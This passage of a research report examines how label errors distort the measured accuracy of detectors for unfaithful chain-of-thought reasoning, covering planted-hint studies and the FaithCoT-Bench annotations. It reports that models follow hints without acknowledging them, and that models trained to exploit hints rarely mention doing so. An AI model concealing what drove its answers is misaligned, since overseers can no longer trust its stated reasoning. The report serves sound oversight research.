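The same thing happens when software and people interpret the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image as the software, or the source of the labels was unclear. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the labels came from people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% when they came from specialists reading separate three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also used different patients and sample sizes, so the reference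 may explain only part of the gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish this problem from incorporation bias, which arises when the result of the test forms part of the reference. Hiding the software's result from the readers prevents incorporation bias, but it doesn't help them see a lesion that isn't visible on the X-ray. An LLM judge and a human reader who both see only the chain of thought have the same limitation. If the text contains no sign of an influence, both are likely to miss it, and their agreement will count as a success for the judge.

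### Correcting for a reference of known accuracy

If researchers know the panel's error rates and the errors are independent, they can recover the detector's true accuracy from the observed counts. The first step is to find the number of truly unfaithful chains, U. The panel labels 70% of these and 5% of the others as unfaithful, and it labelled 180 in total:

180 = 0.70 × U + 0.05 × (1,000 − U), so U = 200.

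Under independence the panel has the same error rates among the flagged chains, so the same calculation works there. The detector flagged 240 chains, of which the panel labelled 116 unfaithful. If x of the 240 are truly unfaithful,

116 = 0.70 × x + 0.05 × (240 − x), so x = 160.

The detector's sensitivity is 160/200, or 0.80. The panel also labelled 64 of the 760 unflagged chains unfaithful, which implies that 40 truly are and 720 are not. The specificity is 720/800, or 0.90. More generally, if a reference labels m out of n chains unfaithful,

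estimated number truly unfaithful = [m − n × (1 − Sp_R)] / (Se_R + Sp_R − 1).

Gart and Buck (1966) and Staquet and colleagues (1981) published corrections of this kind. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) show in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* that the two are equivalent. In their simulations, the correction worked well when errors were independent, whether the reference was better or worse than the new test. It sometimes gave impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, and it performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

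Impossible values also occur with real data. When Umemneku Chikere and colleagues corrected the results of two fluorescence devices for detecting tooth decay, the sensitivities were 1.04 and 1.09. In another part of the same dental data, the estimated prevalence was 120%.

Applying the correction to the invented detector shows what happens when the independence assumption fails. The detector's true accuracy is 0.80 and 0.90 in every row, and the correction uses the panel's true error rates.

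| Errors | Apparent sensitivity / specificity | "Corrected" sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| A quarter of the way to full sharing | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Halfway | 0.82 / 0.89 | 1.05 / 0.96 |
| Shared as fully as possible | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 1.02 |

The impossible values at least show that something is wrong. The second row is more dangerous because 0.92 and 0.93 look like excellent results, and nothing in the table of counts would reveal the error.

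Wrong assumptions about the panel's accuracy also distort the corrected estimates. The corrected sensitivity depends only on the panel's assumed specificity, and the corrected specificity only on its assumed sensitivity. If the panel's true specificity were 0.95 but the researchers assumed 0.97, they would calculate a detector sensitivity of 0.73. If they assumed 0.93, they would get 0.90.

At 2% prevalence, an error of one percentage point in the panel's assumed specificity is enough to ruin the estimate of the detector's sensitivity. Assuming a specificity of 0.96 gives a sensitivity of 0.50, while assuming 0.94 gives an impossible 3.09. This happens because the correction subtracts the panel's expected false alarms from its total number of positive labels, and when unfaithful chains are rare, those false alarms make up most of the total.

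Measuring the panel's accuracy in the usual way would require another reference, which raises the original problem again. Obradović points out that information can also come from other sources, including laboratory performance and practitioners' experience with a test. He also notes that the usual practice of treating the reference as perfect assumes at least as much, because it sets both error-free rates to exactly 1.

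His own method drops the independence assumption and gives a range instead of a single answer. In the example with independent errors, the detector and the panel both marked 116 chains as unfaithful. The panel mislabelled 40 faithful chains as unfaithful, and up to 40 of the 116 could be these chains, so between 76 and 116 are truly unfaithful. The detector also flagged 124 chains that the panel labelled faithful. The panel missed 60 unfaithful chains, so between 0 and 60 of the 124 could be unfaithful. The detector therefore caught between 76 and 176 of the 200 unfaithful chains, which puts its sensitivity between 0.38 and 0.88. Its specificity rises with its sensitivity and lies between 0.795 and 0.92.

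That range is wide, and it assumes the researchers know the panel's accuracy exactly. If they know it only approximately, they can repeat the calculation for every plausible value and combine the ranges. To narrow the result, they need either a better reference or an assumption about how the errors are related.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, a popular shortcut, evaluators accept the label whenever the detector and the reference agree, and send only the disagreements to a third, usually more expensive test. This seems efficient because most chains never need the third test.

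A label can be wrong even when the detector and the panel agree on it. With independent errors, they disagree on 188 of the 1,000 chains. Suppose a perfect third test gives the correct label for all 188. Among the remaining chains, both flagged 4 faithful ones and both missed 12 unfaithful ones, and these 16 keep their wrong labels. The detector's measured sensitivity is then 164/192, or 0.85, and its measured specificity is 732/808, or 0.91. Both are too high because the remaining wrong labels all match the detector's own errors, which are therefore counted as correct.

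The same procedure would make even a detector that flagged half of all chains at random appear to have a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.53, for a Youden's J of 0.16 instead of zero. If the original detector and the panel made as many of the same errors as possible, the detector's measured sensitivity would be 1.00 and its measured specificity 0.95, even with a perfect third test.

*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias is usually upward. In their 2019 review of methods, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that experts typically advise against the procedure. They describe modified versions that also re-check some of the cases where the two tests agree, but think more research is needed on whether these versions remove enough of the bias. If researchers re-checked a random sample of the agreements with a perfect third test, they could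 estimate how many shared errors remain in the rest.

### Combining several references

Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference using a fixed rule. For example, they could call a chain unfaithful if either of two panels does, or only if both do. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues stress that the composite must not include the test being evaluated, because that would cause incorporation bias.

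Suppose a second panel is exactly as accurate as the first, and all errors are independent. The detector's true accuracy is still 0.80 and 0.90, and prevalence is 20%.

| Reference | Reference sensitivity / specificity | Detector's apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One panel | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.64 / 0.85 |
| Either panel | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.88 |
| Both panels | 0.49 / 0.998 | 0.79 / 0.82 |

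Neither rule improves both the detector's apparent sensitivity and its apparent specificity. The "either" rule catches more unfaithful chains but includes both panels' false alarms, which lowers apparent sensitivity. The "both" rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses half of the unfaithful chains, which lowers apparent specificity. Because the direction of the tradeoff is predictable, a researcher who cares mainly about sensitivity could reasonably choose the "both" rule.

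Composite references can dilute shared errors without removing bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of a test with a true sensitivity of 80%. When the test is scored against a single reference that never gives false positives but misses half of all cases, its measured sensitivity is also 80% if the two tests' errors are independent. It rises to 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients. Against a composite reference, the measured sensitivity is about 53% in both situations. The correlation affects the composite estimate much less, but that estimate is further from the true 80%.

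Young's pipeline is a "both" composite: it flags a chain only if a keyword search and a panel of models both flag it. The keyword search would therefore have a sensitivity of 100% by construction if it were evaluated against the pipeline's labels.

### Knee X-rays scored twice

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show that changing the reference labels can change a study's conclusion. They asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier and once without. The students' accuracy, scored against the labels in the public repository that supplied the X-rays, rose from 60.4% without help to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002).

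A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Against their labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the effect was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Two secondary analyses found a small gain that was just significant, so the classifier may still have helped.

But the second comparison used only 27 of the 50 images. The main analysis left out the other 23, which the panel had graded as doubtful osteoarthritis. When Baltay and colleagues scored the same 27 images with the original repository labels, the gain wasn't significant either (p = 0.087), and the estimated effect was about the same size as with the panel's labels. So the change in the main result came mostly from dropping the 23 images.

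To separate the two explanations, they also kept all 50 images and assigned the doubtful ones to a single class. The effect nearly disappeared when they counted the doubtful images as healthy, and it was smaller and not significant when they counted them as diseased. So changing the labels also mattered, but how much depended on an arbitrary choice of how to label almost half the images.

It isn't clear that the panel was closer to the truth. Before their discussion, the three readers' agreement on whether an image showed osteoarthritis had a kappa of only 0.38, and their grades were higher on average than the repository's. Baltay and colleagues accept that the panel may simply have had a different threshold.

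The classifier's apparent benefit was largest on the 23 doubtful images. Judged by the repository's labels, seeing the classifier's answer led students to change 116 decisions on these images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. The classifier was trained on labels from the same repository, so its answers could lead students towards the repository's labels for doubtful cases, whether or not those labels were medically correct. A probe trained and scored on planted-hint labels could likewise get credit for matching those labels, whether or not they are correct.

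## Labels from planted hints and other constructions

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork about true labels by supplying the cause of a model's answer themselves. If they add a professor's opinion to a prompt and the answer changes to match it, they have good reason to think the opinion caused the change. They then only have to check whether the chain of thought mentions the opinion's influence.

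### The hint procedure

Young sets out the usual procedure for a multiple-choice question:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the case only if the new answer differs from the old one and matches the hint.
4. Judge whether the chain acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, label it unfaithful.

Only cases that pass the third step get a label. Mirtaheri and Belkin call these cases motivated. They call a case resistant if the model keeps its original answer despite the hint, and aligned if the original answer already matched the hint.

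*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, calculates the acknowledgment rate over all explanations, not just those where the answer changed. A low rate calculated this way doesn't imply unfaithfulness, because there is no influence to disclose when the hint didn't affect the answer.

The procedure goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Young, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts by placing the correct answers in a pattern of positions or by attributing answers to authority figures. Models followed these cues without mentioning them on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

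Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains before they answer. They used seven cues, including a professor's opinion, a black square beside one option, and a user asking "Are you sure?" When the professor's opinion switched the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the opinion's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. The test therefore labelled 41% of these chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 93% of those from the ordinary model unfaithful. Almost no chain from any model acknowledged the influence of "Are you sure?"

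Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint on general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. In their main results, as Young reports them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, so 75% and 61% of the chains were unfaithful. When their training led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

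Young borrowed the six kinds of hint but worded them more explicitly, and labelled 25% of DeepSeek-R1's chains unfaithful. Three studies have therefore reported unfaithfulness rates of 41%, 61% and 25% for models named DeepSeek-R1. Young suggests that the hint wording, a different judging standard and updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference.

The placement of a hint also affects how often models acknowledge using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. All 15 were less likely to acknowledge tailoring their answers when the same text came through a software tool instead of in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

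### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model's answer to a question can change from one run to the next, or after a trivial change of wording. If the answer switches to the hinted option by chance, the hint had no influence that the chain of thought should have mentioned, but the procedure still labels the chain unfaithful.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions with a hint, and 250 answers change to the hinted option. In a control run without the hint, 50 answers change to that option. So up to 50 of the 250 cases labeled as influenced, or a fifth, are due to chance. The true number may be lower, because the hint could have caused some changes that would have happened without it.

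This example assumes the worst case, in which all 50 are due to chance, and a model that acknowledges the hint in 40% of the cases where the hint really had an effect.

| Why the answer moved | Acknowledges hint | Doesn't acknowledge hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Chance | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 170 chains labelled unfaithful, 50 (29%) are mislabelled, compared with 20% of all 250 chains. The errors are concentrated in the unfaithful group because answers that changed by chance almost never come with an acknowledgment of the hint. Including these chains also lowers the measured acknowledgment rate from 40% (80/200) to 32% (80/250).

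Chua and Evans measured the background rate of answer changes by adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" to the prompt. This changed 1.1% to 4.2% of answers, depending on the model. These changes could be to any option, so chance changes to one particular option should be less common.

Chance switches are a small problem when the hint is strong. The professor's opinion switched 18.7% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, against a background rate of 1.3%, so chance could explain at most about 7% of the switches. But when Chua and Evans inserted an answer as if the model had already given it, only 2.2% of the Gemini reasoning model's answers switched. Its background rate was 1.4%, so chance could explain up to 64% of those switches.

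Young did not correct for chance. His counts imply that the stolen answer key moved about 54% of answers to the hinted option and the claim about an earlier answer moved 11%. A sixth manipulation, which reordered the options so that the target came first, moved only 3%. If 2% of answers would have moved to the target anyway, chance would account for 4% of the moves with the answer key, 18% with the claim about an earlier answer and 64% with the reordering.

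Chance therefore makes models seem to conceal weak hints more. In Young's data, the earlier-answer hint had the lowest acknowledgment rate of the five text hints, at 35.5%. Removing an 18% share of chance moves would raise this to about 43%, still far below the 79.4% for the stolen-key hint, so chance probably explains only a small part of the difference.

Young also ran each question only once without a hint and compared all six hinted answers with that single run. If a model usually picks the target option but happened to pick another one in the unhinted run, it could give its usual answer in all six hinted runs, and each would count as influenced by the hint.

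#### Designs that reduce chance switching

*CRoS* (2026) takes open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and adds hints that point to a wrong answer. Without a short list of options, the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by accident, although a common mistake could still match it.

Angdembay and colleagues selected problems that a model had got wrong once, then hinted at the correct answer, which the model might well have found on a second try. Llama, one of their two models, solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems when sampled once more without the hint.

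Gema and colleagues compared each answer with a matched run that had no cue, and kept only cases where the model hadn't taken a firm position in that run. This removes opinions the model would have expressed anyway, but it doesn't rule out chance agreement. Each topic had two sides and the cues favoured each side equally often, so answers that took a side at random would match the cue half the time. The observed match rates, pooled across models, were between 43% and 58%, which makes the matches alone weak evidence that the cues caused them.

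### Influence that leaves the answer unchanged

A hint can also affect a model without changing the sampled answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this by asking three small models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint. They attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog, and tested each model on 800 pairings of a question with a hinted option.

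They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of an answer's odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. For each model and source, the hint raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by about the same average amount whether its original probability was 10% or 90%, so it multiplied the odds by a roughly constant factor. Hints from the professor had the largest effect, and hints from the dog had about as much effect as hints from the friend.

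Suppose a hint multiplies an answer's odds by four. If the answer had a probability of 20%, its odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so its probability rises to 50%.

| Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Minimum share of hinted answers that needed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 71% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 97% | 8% |

The last column is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the model gives the hinted answer without and with the hint. It is the smallest share of the hinted answers given with the hint present that can be due to the hint.

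In the first row, the hint more than triples the probability of the hinted answer, yet 83% of hinted runs give a different one. The usual procedure leaves those runs out or counts them as uninfluenced, even though the hint affected the model in the same way as in the runs that switched. In the third row, the procedure would label many runs as influenced, although the model often gives the hinted answer without the hint. A single pair of runs therefore gives a noisy yes-or-no label for influence that varies by degree.

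Repeated sampling estimates both probabilities, so researchers can set a minimum effect or report a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. However, it takes much more compute. Guo and colleagues used 500 samples per condition for two of their models and 200 for the third. Those models were small, and the effect size varied considerably between questions, so a constant factor may not describe larger models or any individual question well.

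Influence is hardest to establish when the hint agrees with the model's original answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin treat these cases as uninfluenced, but the model may still have relied on the hint. Chua and Evans found that when the Gemini reasoning model credited a professor's opinion for its answer, the answer had switched in only 24% of cases. They counted the rest as false positives. Some of these may be false reports of influence, but others could be accurate reports that the opinion strengthened an answer the model was already inclined to give. Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint can't distinguish the two kinds of report.

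A hint's influence may also be hard to locate within a chain of thought. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint biases the model subtly and gradually as it writes, rather than at a single step. To investigate, it restarts the model from different points in the chain and compares the resulting answers.

### Mistakes about acknowledgment

Even if the hint did change the answer, a judge still has to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Chua and Evans told their LLM judge that the chain had to present the hint as the reason for choosing that answer over another, and that repeating the hint was not enough. Gema and colleagues similarly required a stated decision to tailor the answer. Judges also make mistakes when applying an agreed standard.

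The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* had a sensitivity of 0.89 but a specificity of only 0.31, despite 80% agreement with human annotations. If a judge with the same error rates labelled the 250 switched chains in the example above, it would correctly flag about 107 of the 120 unfaithful chains, but also about 55 of the 80 that acknowledged the hint and 45 of the 50 that switched by chance. Only about half of its unfaithful labels would be right. The specificity estimate relies on just 16 chains, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

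Gema and colleagues had two LLM judges from different companies label every chain. The judges' agreement on whether a chain stated a decision to follow the cue was 0.75 on Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The second judge found more acknowledgments for every model, but the two ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Chua and Evans likewise found that changing the judge's prompt changed the acknowledgment rates but affected all models about equally. Comparisons between models may therefore be more reliable than the rates themselves, though a detector's sensitivity and specificity depend on the individual labels.

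### Incorporation bias

A detector that looks for mentions of the hint benefits from incorporation bias, because the reference labels come from the same check.

If the labelling judge reads the 250 switched chains perfectly, it labels the 170 without an acknowledgment unfaithful. A detector that applies the same rule flags the same 170 and appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of 1.00. But 50 of those chains switched by chance and are faithful, so the detector has wrongly flagged 50 of the 130 faithful chains, and its true specificity is 0.62.

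A perfect detector would flag only the 120 chains that really hide an influence, and not the chance moves. Its sensitivity against the hint labels would be 120/170, or 0.71, so the evaluation would rank it below a detector that repeats the labelling procedure's mistakes.

Researchers can prevent this by basing the label on the model's answers instead of its wording. Mirtaheri and Belkin first removed chains that mentioned the hint, so their detectors could not rely on searching for mentions. Among the remaining chains that ended in the hinted answer, the detectors had to separate those where the model had switched to that answer from those where it had given it all along.

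This design still has the errors caused by chance switching and by influence on aligned answers. The groups may also differ in other ways. In the hint data of Angdembay and colleagues, the faithful chains came from problems the model had solved without help, and the unfaithful ones from problems it had first got wrong. A probe given only the question could therefore partly tell the groups apart, with an AUROC of about 0.65 for both models. Some of a detector's score could come from picking out difficult problems.

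### Instructing a model or editing its knowledge

A more direct way to create unfaithful chains is to tell a model the answer and ask it to justify that answer convincingly. Angdembay and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. For faithful examples, they used chains from problems that the same model had solved unaided. Labelling the justifications unfaithful assumes that the model worked backwards from the given answer. But a model that can solve the problem might do so instead, and its reasoning would then be genuine.

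In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead change what a model treats as true. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, tests whether a metric can distinguish a model's real reason from a false one. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital, then ask both copies whether Paris is the capital. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

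The metric being tested scores the faithfulness of both explanations for the same copy. It gets 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Diagnosticity is the average over all pairs, so random scoring gives 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested the metrics on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and questions that require several reasoning steps. The best metric overall was a version of the dots test that measured the fall in the answer's probability. Its diagnosticity ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 across the tasks and two models. The yes-or-no version scored between 0.44 and 0.50 on the one model where they compared the two versions. Many pairs probably counted as ties because both members received the same verdict.

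These labels are correct only if the edit worked and the model used the edited fact to reach its answer. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It did so in nearly all fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, which relied on changing the capitals of countries. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that these edits conflicted with facts the models had already learned well.

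Failed edits can make a good metric look useless. If a share s of the pairs has correct labels, and a metric identifies the truly faithful explanation with probability a regardless of whether the label is correct, its measured diagnosticity is

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a).

A metric that is right 90% of the time would score 0.58 if 60% of the labels were correct, and 0.42 if only 40% were. If half were correct, every metric would score 0.50. One metric's diagnosticity on the analogy task was 0.32 for one model and 0.94 for the other. Because the labels are so doubtful, it is hard to say whether the metric or the edits caused the difference.

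The explanations in the main experiments also differ from ordinary chains of thought in two ways. Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting the new fact in the prompt, so an unfaithful explanation often contradicted the prompt. They also supplied the explanations instead of having the edited models write them. When one model did write its own, its explanations for analogies and object counting often failed to reflect the edit. The framework therefore tests whether a metric can detect a false reason supplied by someone else, which may be easier than detecting a model's own misleading account.

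### Why constructed labels are still useful

Researchers who plant a hint in a prompt know exactly what they changed. If they choose at random which prompts receive the hint, a difference in answers between prompts with and without it is evidence of its average effect, even if nobody understands the model's internal workings. Reading an ordinary chain of thought provides no comparable evidence about what caused the answer.

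Constructed labels are also cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 chains, or about half a cent each. Researchers can therefore repeat an experiment with different wording to see whether the results hold. When Angdembay and colleagues replaced a user's suggestion with a note about an answer key, the AUROC of the step-deletion score barely changed, from 0.389 to 0.390 for one model and from 0.251 to 0.270 for the other. The score was worse than chance with both hints, so the original wording doesn't explain its failure.

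Researchers can also measure some of the label errors directly. They can rerun the model without the hint to see how often its answers change by chance, and have human annotators check a sample of the judge's verdicts. For the 250 switched chains, the reruns would show that up to 50 of the 170 unfaithful labels could be wrong. Researchers could then correct the detector's measured accuracy, or at least put limits on it.

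## Labels from human readers

Researchers can use planted hints to label only the chains of thought they have set up in advance. For ordinary questions, they usually ask people to read the chain and judge whether it is faithful. The quality of these labels depends on how much a reader can tell from the text about what the model did.

### What a reader can tell from the text

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people can't judge faithfulness. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible (convincing), but to judge whether it is faithful they would have to understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. They therefore advised researchers not to use human judgement to evaluate faithfulness.

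Angdembay and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the model got an algebra problem wrong. In the second, after a hint towards the correct answer, it wrote a coherent derivation of that answer and never mentioned the hint. Nothing in the second chain distinguishes it from genuine reasoning, and it may be genuine, since the model often solved such problems on a second try.

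Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can identify which earlier sentence in a reasoning chain affects a later one. They took chains that two reasoning models had written for easy school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and recorded whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a chosen later point. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these chains. For each question, they saw four earlier sentences and the start of the changed later sentence, and had to pick the only one of the four whose removal caused the change.

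Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A technical background, familiarity with reasoning models and time spent on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

The task is harder than it sounds, and perhaps a little unfair. In one question the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the sentence that gave the distance. Without that filler, the model began its next sentence differently, though it might have reached the 60 metres a sentence later. Removing a sentence can therefore change the wording that follows without changing the reasoning. So the experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how one sentence affects another, which is weaker than showing that they can't recognise an unfaithful chain.

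Readers can identify some unfaithful chains without access to the model. If a model argues for option A and then answers B without explanation, the argument can't be a full account of how it reached B. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies much more strongly to chains that read well. Readers' "unfaithful" labels may therefore be more reliable than their "faithful" ones, at least when the "unfaithful" labels are based on a clear contradiction.

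### How FaithCoT-Bench labelled its chains

Shen, Wang and colleagues released FaithCoT-Bench in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its 378 questions cover four domains: logic problems from a Chinese civil service exam, factual questions that invite common misconceptions, algebra word problems, and difficult biomedical questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. The published analysis covers 1,183 reasoning chains, with 389 (33%) labeled "unfaithful".

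Two annotators, both experts in language-model reasoning, worked in three rounds:

1. Each labelled every chain separately, recorded a confidence level and, for unfaithful chains, noted the reason and the steps responsible.
2. They discussed disagreements and low-confidence cases, trying to persuade each other. From the patterns that kept recurring, they drew up a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness.
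3. They checked each other's labels against the list until they agreed, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

The eight signs fall into two categories.

| Category | Sign | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Selective explanation | Much detail in favour of the chosen answer, little on the alternatives |
| | Opaque analysis of other options | Perfunctory or unclear reasons for rejecting them |
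| | Revised conclusions | Earlier steps distorted or contradicted to fit the final answer |
| | Unsupported confidence | Certainty without adequate evidence |
| Spurious reasoning chain | Skipped step | A jump to the conclusion |
| | Unexplained reversal | An earlier claim overturned without a reason |
| | Weak or irrelevant justification | Steps only loosely connected to the options |
| | Invalid reasoning | Mostly incoherent or irrelevant steps |

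Post-hoc reasoning accounts for 42% of the unfaithful chains and spurious reasoning for 58%. The most common signs are skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%).

Post-hoc reasoning is roughly what this report calls rationalisation. Spurious reasoning is harder to classify, because a skipped step might be incompleteness, but nonsensical algebra might accurately record a model's nonsensical reasoning. Under the annotators' instructions, a chain with logical errors can be faithful, so the last sign in the table fits the definition poorly.

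Some individual labels are debatable too. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concluded that it didn't stand for anything, and chose that option, which was correct. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its previous reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find a claim in the chain that was overturned. The only reason recorded for another chain's label is that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

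### How eleven detectors scored

Shen, Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors against these labels, including random guessing and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. They report an F1 score for each model and domain, and the table shows averages of those scores. The two token-probability methods and perplexity need access to the model's probabilities, so they have scores only for the two open models.

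| Family | Detector | Llama and Qwen | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| | Perplexity | 0.37 | – |
| Perturbation | Adding mistakes | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| | Shuffling the options | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| | Removing steps | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| | Answering early | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| | Paraphrasing | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Token probabilities | Answer tracing | 0.47 | – |
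| | Information gain | 0.38 | – |
| LLM judges | Step-Judge | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| | Faithful-Judge | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Step-Judge checks each step for errors, while Faithful-Judge assesses whether the whole chain reflects the model's reasoning. The judges clearly did best. Most of the other detectors' F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every chain in the collection would give an F1 score of about 0.50.

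Faithful-Judge had a much lower F1 score on the two commercial models. Shen, Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains. But part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when unfaithful chains are rarer, as they were among the commercial models. A detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would have an F1 of 0.76 at 40% prevalence and 0.62 at 20%. The F1 of random guessing also fell, from 0.40 to 0.25, which more plausible writing can't explain. On the logic questions, Faithful-Judge's agreement with the human labels was highest for GPT-4o-mini, with a kappa of 0.59, against 0.46 for Llama, 0.47 for Qwen and 0.30 for Gemini.

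### The labels as a reference standard

Four models answering 378 questions should produce 1,512 chains, but FaithCoT-Bench includes only 1,183 in its analysis. Some of the missing 329 were probably unusable for other reasons, and the paper doesn't report how many were discarded because the annotators couldn't agree. Discarding chains over disagreement removes the hardest cases, which would normally raise a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on clear chains, but only 0.55 for both on unclear ones. If a fifth of the chains are unclear, its sensitivity and specificity on the whole collection are 0.75 and 0.83, but an evaluation that leaves out the unclear chains reports 0.80 and 0.90. It is a conjecture that FaithCoT-Bench inflates scores in this way, since nobody has published detector results on the discarded chains. A detector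 that reads activations might even do relatively well on chains whose text is ambiguous.

A more serious concern is that the eight signs are features of the text, which an LLM judge can read as easily as a person. The judge prompt in the paper also describes unfaithfulness in much the same terms as the annotators' instructions, including justifications written after the fact, contradictions and hidden steps.

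Suppose 200 of 1,000 chains are truly unfaithful, and visible signs of unfaithfulness appear in 100 of those and in 80 of the 800 faithful chains. Two annotators each label a chain unfaithful if and only if it shows these signs. Their kappa is 1, but their labels have a sensitivity of only 0.50. The table compares a judge that looks for the same signs with a probe whose errors are unrelated to the signs.

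| Detector | True sensitivity / specificity | Measured sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that looks for the signs | 0.50 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Probe | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.49 / 0.81 |

The worse detector gets a perfect score. Shared signs would therefore tend to favour the LLM judges in FaithCoT-Bench and penalise the perturbation and token-probability methods. The direction of this bias is fairly safe to assume, but its size is unknown. The judges could also have scored best because they are better detectors.

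Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct, which may have given them another cue. The annotators labelled 52% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of chains with right answers. A judge that can work out the correct answer would therefore agree with the labels more often, even if correctness had nothing to do with faithfulness.

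The labels also differ between versions. In the public release that Angdembay and colleagues examined, 1,303 chains have a detailed label, and 340 of them (26%) count as unfaithful. A separate yes-or-no label marks 382 of the same chains as unfaithful and disagrees with the detailed label on 56. A detector that reproduced the detailed labels perfectly would have a sensitivity of only 0.87 and a specificity of 0.99 against the yes-or-no labels. Such inconsistency would usually lower a detector's measured accuracy.

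### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Shen, Wang and colleagues cite the annotators' kappa, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four domains, as evidence that the labels are trustworthy. But they describe it as the final agreement, after two annotators had discussed their differences and dropped the cases they couldn't settle, which almost guarantees a high value. The kappa from the first round, when the annotators were still judging separately, would be more informative.

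A high kappa affects how people interpret the results, because it suggests that the labels need no correction. It doesn't change any detector's measured accuracy.

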